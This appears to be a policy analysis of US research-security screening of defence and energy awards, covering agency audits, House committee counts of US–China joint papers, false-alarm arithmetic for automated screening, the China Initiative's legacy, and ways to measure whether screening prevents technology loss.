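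The directive also orders a year-long damage assessment of selected cases, including some that a House committee had raised. Work was to start within 45 days, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026), so the assessment should end in early 2027. It could be the most useful part of the directive, because it covers what the United States lost as well as which forms were missing. But if officials choose only cases that already looked suspicious, they will learn little about how often ordinary awards go wrong.

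The department has since passed some of the work to universities. DefenseScoop reported that it told 30 universities and institutes to audit their foreign connections. To stay eligible for federal research money, they had to report to the Department of War by 31 August 2026 and end problematic partnerships.

### Audits at the Department of Energy

Auditors were more positive about the DOE office that vets grants and loans through the three-phase review. After an 18-month audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the office had enough resources and authority but had not formally documented some of its controls or finished moving its procedures into one electronic system. These faults are modest, and managers accepted both of the audit's recommendations. The audit covered the office's capacity and procedures, so it does not show whether reviewers made the right decisions.

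DOE did worse on its rules about work for foreign governments. Order 486.1A bans participation in foreign talent programmes and restricts other activities that foreign governments sponsor. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025) lists five recommendations for the department and its laboratories. The Federal Oversight Advisory Body, which maintains the Risk Matrix and sets the standard for sensitive research, had also failed to follow the order. That gives laboratories less reason to comply.

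In a separate audit of purchasing, the DOE Office of Inspector General found that the department did not always assess the supply-chain risks of the technology it bought, even when the vendor was under foreign ownership, control or influence. For AI, this could mean that an office began using a model before anyone had traced where it came from.

In December 2020 GAO advised the Pentagon and DOE to write down how they deal with researchers who fail to disclose foreign ties. Both agreed, but neither had finished by August 2025, according to GAO's *Research Security* (2026). In technology transfer, the main evidence is still GAO's 2024 audit, which found that the laboratories checked licensees inconsistently.

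DOE is reviewing its whole approach to research security, including who is responsible for what. Ison, chief of staff to DOE's under secretary for science, told a House committee in July that the department wants to apply lessons from its vetting of foreign nationals to other areas, such as financial checks on companies (Ison 2026, *Protecting American Innovation*).

### How the House committee counted joint papers

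In September 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in *Fox in the Henhouse* that about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 acknowledged Pentagon support and involved Chinese entities. The papers drew on more than 300 grants. According to the report, over 700 of the papers involved China's defence research and industrial base.

The committee's staff began with Digital Science's Dimensions, a commercial publication database that records authors' institutions and the funding they acknowledge. They then investigated the Chinese co-authors and institutions, mostly in Chinese-language sources, for links to the military or to talent programmes. The committee counted "PRC entities", which include ordinary universities, although some news accounts describe the partners as the Chinese government. It noted that many of the grants began before the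 period it studied.

One of its examples that concerns AI directly is a 2025 paper on sequential decision-making, which researchers in Texas and Arizona wrote with colleagues at two Chinese universities. One was Beihang University, which has close ties to the Chinese military and has been on the Entity List since 2001. The paper was supported by a US Navy grant for planning missions for swarms of autonomous systems. Even if the mathematics was harmless, it is fair to ask why the Navy paid for work with Beihang.

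The committee's totals have varied. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), a press release issued the same day, gives about 800 defence-linked papers instead of just over 700. In July 2026 the committee's chairman, Moolenaar (2026), in *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement*, attributed about 2,400 papers to the same report without explaining the increase. A similar study of DOE, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Containment Breach* (2025), found about 4,350 papers and more than 730 awards and contracts.

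University representatives found errors in the Pentagon study, which the committee prepared partly with AI tools. According to Military Times, the committee named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. The committee also treated a paper on single-electron transistors by an author with Chinese military ties as Pentagon-funded, although the paper only cited work funded by the US military. The committee declined to comment on either case. Two errors do not discredit a list of 1,400 papers, but nobody has published an error rate from a random sample of it.

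### Why a joint paper is weak evidence

Papers with several authors often combine work from groups that never met. One group may have supplied a sample or run a calculation, and each author usually acknowledges all their own grants. A paper can therefore list a Pentagon grant and a Chinese military university even though nobody funded by the grant shared data with the university. Affiliations can also mislead because, as COGR points out, papers come out long after the work. A student who did the research in Ohio may be listed under a new employer in Shanghai.

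A paper with Chinese coauthors is not usually an illegal transfer, because the fundamental research exclusion generally applies even to work with nationals of countries of concern, according to Mondaq. Anyone in China can read the finished paper, whoever wrote it. The added risk comes from the know-how that coauthors share while working together, which publication databases don't record.

Collaboration can still do harm. The House committee describes a Duke University laboratory that built a prototype "invisibility cloak" against microwaves in 2006 with Air Force money. A Chinese doctoral student, Ruopeng Liu, encouraged work with a laboratory in China and allegedly passed it Duke's unpublished research. By 2018 Chinese state media reported mass production of similar materials for stealth uses. The committee also obtained a document, attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, that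 credits an American professor's 12-year partnership with helping China develop materials for advanced weapons. This is much stronger evidence than a count of papers because it describes what China gained, although Chinese officials may have exaggerated the benefit to justify their spending.

Moolenaar's main objection is to taxpayers paying for any research with China's defence institutions. On that view, the joint paper is itself the problem, whether or not anyone can prove harm. This is a reasonable position on how to spend public money, and it supports a ban on funding such partnerships. But the totals should not be used as a measure of stolen technology.

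The Pentagon now requires measures to reduce the risk when a researcher's co-author has taken part in a malign talent programme in the past five years, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*.

### False alarms among 27,000 awards

Screening for something rare produces mostly false alarms, even with a good tool. Suppose that 27 of the Pentagon's 27,000 awards, or one in a thousand, would lead to a harmful loss of technology, and that an automated tool catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. These rates are invented, because nobody has published the real ones.

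The tool would flag about 24 of the 27 harmful awards (0.90 × 27 = 24.3) and about 1,349 of the 26,973 harmless ones (0.05 × 26,973). Fewer than 2 percent of the roughly 1,373 flagged awards would therefore be harmful. An official who refused every flagged award would turn away more than 50 harmless projects for each harmful one.

If a trained analyst then examines every flagged award, upholding 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly upholding 5 percent of the harmless ones, about 22 harmful and 67 harmless awards would remain flagged. Roughly one in four of the remaining flags would be correct, but the two stages together would miss five harmful awards, compared with three for the tool alone.

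| Assumed harmful awards | Stage | Flags | Harmful | Harmless | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Tool alone | 1,373 | 24 | 1,349 | 1.8% |
| 27 | Tool, then analyst | 89 | 22 | 67 | 24% |
| 270 | Tool alone | 1,580 | 243 | 1,337 | 15% |
| 270 | Tool, then analyst | 286 | 219 | 67 | 77% |

The lower rows show that the same tool is far more reliable if harmful awards are ten times as common. The dispute over screening is therefore partly about how common harmful awards are, which neither side knows. Whether someone expects most flags to be correct or mistaken depends on how widespread they think foreign exploitation is.

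The tool's main benefit is saving time. The Pentagon's two overseers could spend over two and a half hours on each of the 1,373 flags, compared with eight minutes on each award without the tool. Wrongly flagging fewer harmless awards would reduce false alarms more than catching more of the real cases would. Catching every real case would leave the share of flags that are correct at about 2 percent, while cutting the rate of wrongly flagged harmless awards from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise it to about 8 percent.

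The analyst helps this much only if the analyst and the tool make different mistakes. If the tool treats an old affiliation as current and the analyst checks the same database, both will be wrong. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told Military Times that investigators had made such errors before AI tools existed. An overworked analyst may also defer to the tool. If analysts upheld 20 percent of the flags on innocent projects, about 270 of those projects would remain under suspicion.

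Two people with long experience of this work agree that it needs human review. David Cattler, who led the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency until September, values automation because there are so many alerts, but he wants analysts to assess context and intent. Jeffrey Stoff spent 18 years as an intelligence analyst and contributed data to the House committee's count. He would use AI for the laborious work of matching names against lists, but he thinks a computer cannot detect every sign of a harmful relationship.

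Technology transfers are few enough to avoid much of this problem. If each licence took four hours, two people could examine all 863 active patent licences from DOE's laboratories and other facilities in about a year, without a tool to pick out suspicious ones. Licences to unpatented code and weights would add to the total, but probably not by thousands.

### The China Initiative

Much of the present caution about false suspicion comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft. The initiative later expanded to academics accused of hiding Chinese jobs or money. About 30 percent of its 77 cases were of this kind, according to Military Times. In many of them, the researcher had not been required to disclose the tie, or the tie did not exist.

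The academics were mostly charged with offences such as false statements, fraud and tax violations, not spying. Juries convicted Charles Lieber and Feng Tao, but only Lieber's convictions stood. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee engineer accused of hiding a Chinese post from NASA, after a first jury could not agree. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology accused of concealing Chinese ties from DOE. DOE officials had reportedly told them that he had not been required to disclose those ties. The department's lack of clarity about what researchers had to disclose had contributed to the case.

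The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who then headed the department's national security division, said he had found no prejudice behind the cases. But he acknowledged that grouping them under that name had encouraged a harmful belief that the department treated people with Chinese ties differently.

A survey published in 2023 by the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues gives some idea of the effect. Of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent questioned at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, around 70 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and about 60 percent had thought of leaving the country. Scientists with the strongest feelings may have been more likely to reply, and the pandemic and hostility towards Asian Americans had also made those years difficult. But the numbers are too large to dismiss, especially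 because some respondents wanted to avoid federal grants, which means agencies would lose good applicants who had done nothing wrong.

The episode shaped later rules. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which governs much of research security, forbids agencies to carry out their policies in a way that targets people by race, ethnicity or national origin. Agencies also agreed on common disclosure forms, which remove much of the doubt about what researchers must report. University officials told GAO that the forms had made the process clearer and less burdensome.

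GAO could test for unequal treatment only at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the only one of five agencies with usable data. NIH received 657 allegations of improper foreign influence between 2017 and 2024, 570 of them involving China. Most of the cases involved Asian researchers. GAO found no statistically significant difference between racial groups in the share of cases that ended in a serious violation. This is some evidence against bias, because if NIH had been pursuing Asian researchers on weaker grounds, a smaller share of their cases should have ended that way. But the comparison covers only people who had already been accused, so it cannot show how many other researchers had similar undisclosed ties but were never examined.

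GAO also found that NIH usually confirmed violations when a university had reported its own researcher, but results were more mixed for allegations from other sources. The universities had probably investigated first, which supports asking someone who knows the person before opening a formal inquiry.

None of the five agencies has tested whether its safeguards against discrimination work. NIH and NASA agreed to run such tests. DOE refused, saying that it had designed its process to prevent discrimination and that its civil rights staff had reviewed it. GAO still recommends a test, which is reasonable because a process designed to prevent discrimination may still fail to prevent it.

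### Delay, paperwork and lost colleagues

Screening has delayed some small business awards, as described earlier, but nobody has published how much time it takes in total. If each of the 1,349 harmless awards flagged in the false-alarm calculation waited two weeks for an analyst, the projects would together lose about 52 years. A two-week wait is a minor nuisance for a university department but a serious problem for a start-up that has to pay its engineers in the meantime.

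Everyone has to do the paperwork, including people whom no tool would flag. *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026), a list kept by the Association of American Universities, runs to many pages of disclosures, certificates and training courses. Five agencies now require research security training, but they differ on when the requirement starts and who must take it. The research security chief of the National Science Foundation (NSF) testified in *Protecting American Innovation* (Keiser, 2026) that NSF is leading work on a single certificate that universities could give to all agencies. A single certificate would cut repetition without removing any check.

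Agencies also need staff to read what they collect. NSF's security office has shrunk from ten people to five since the end of 2024, according to Keiser in the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). Meanwhile, NSF is extending its security reviews to more research programmes.

The clearest loss of staff has been at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Under the entry ban described earlier, the laboratories revoked access for everyone it covered except three people with waivers. Ison cited this as proof of DOE's commitment but did not tell the committee how many people lost access or what work stopped. He also warned that blanket bans elsewhere could harm American science.

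In AI, losing researchers may matter more than delays. Military Times cites Carnegie Endowment for International Peace figures on about 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 percent were still in the United States, but fewer newcomers seem to be following them. The share of NeurIPS authors educated in China who were working in China rose from about 30 percent in 2019 to 68 percent in 2025. Screening cannot explain all of this, because Chinese laboratories have become much better places to work. But officials who turn away a machine-learning researcher should assume that the person has a good alternative in China.

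Researchers under suspicion also have trouble defending themselves, because at most agencies the university answers allegations and files any appeal. Some people GAO interviewed said a university may put its relationship with the funding agency first. If the university quietly removes a researcher from a project, the case may never be counted in statistics on wrongful accusations.

### Losses that stay hidden

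Security officials reply that the counts include only the cases someone noticed. Linwei Ding copied Google's files for about a year before anyone stopped him, and the uses of the Duke research emerged more than a decade after the original work. Undetected spying produces no court case, and a foreign laboratory that benefits from a conversation has no reason to report it. A low number of terminated grants is therefore weak evidence that little is being lost.

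Supporters of screening also argue that protecting only classified work is no longer enough. Ison told the committee that "unclassified does not always mean low risk" when a rival government has made a field a national priority, as China has with AI. On discrimination, the House committee argues that Beijing's recruitment policies target people of Chinese descent, so investigations will involve them more often. The NIH figures are consistent with that, but such targeting does not make a particular researcher more likely to be guilty when the only evidence is a surname or an old affiliation.

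The argument about hidden losses is sound, but officials cannot use it to decide how much screening is worthwhile. Some losses would always go undetected, so the argument would justify doubling the number of reviews again and again. To choose a level, officials need at least a rough estimate of the losses they are missing.

### Evidence that would show prevention

The figures agencies publish mostly record activity. Keiser reported that NSF, acting on its inspector general's investigations, had terminated 20 awards, suspended 72 and recovered or protected more than $20 million. The inspector general also pursues misused money and duplicated research, so some cases may have little to do with foreign states. Even terminating an award over a hidden Chinese post shows only that a researcher broke a rule, not that the agency prevented a loss. Keiser's stronger argument is that early checks let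 the agency correct problems before they cause damage, but these totals don't measure damage avoided.

An agency could get better evidence by choosing approved awards at random and investigating them thoroughly, which would reveal how many bad ones the ordinary review had passed. The Pentagon's new spot checks could do this if officials chose the awards at random. The sample would have to be large, because if 27 of 27,000 awards were harmful, a sample of 1,000 would contain one on average and none more than a third of the time.

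Agencies could also test screeners by submitting invented applicants with hidden foreign owners and counting how many get through. Unlike a random audit, this would measure the catch rate even if no real spies had applied. It would show whether a laboratory's transfer office can trace ownership through two layers of funds to a foreign state bank. GAO has already found some offices weak at this.

Researchers could also study the benefits and costs of screening together, because NSF is introducing its reviews in stages. It began with quantum research in fiscal 2025, added technology programmes in 2026 and plans to add others in late 2027. Researchers could compare fields that had the reviews early with similar fields that got them later, looking at undisclosed posts, foreign patents on funded inventions and the departure of scientists. The comparison would be imperfect because NSF began with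 a sensitive field.

Little evidence of how well screening works is public, partly for good reasons. A foreign intelligence service could use a published catch rate to estimate its chances of success, and publishing proof that a state obtained a technology could expose a source inside that state. The Pentagon does not disclose the criteria or weights in its threat assessments. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep thefts quiet.

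In other cases the figures may not exist. GAO reported in January 2024 that it was hard to determine even whether federal research money had reached foreign entities of concern. At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), Defense Department official Jason Day spoke of an urgent need to understand the impact of research security policies. NSF now funds research on the scale of the risks and on ways to assess the harm. Agencies that cannot publish their results could still give their catch and error rates to congressional committees or GAO in classified form, so that outsiders could judge whether screening is worth its cost.
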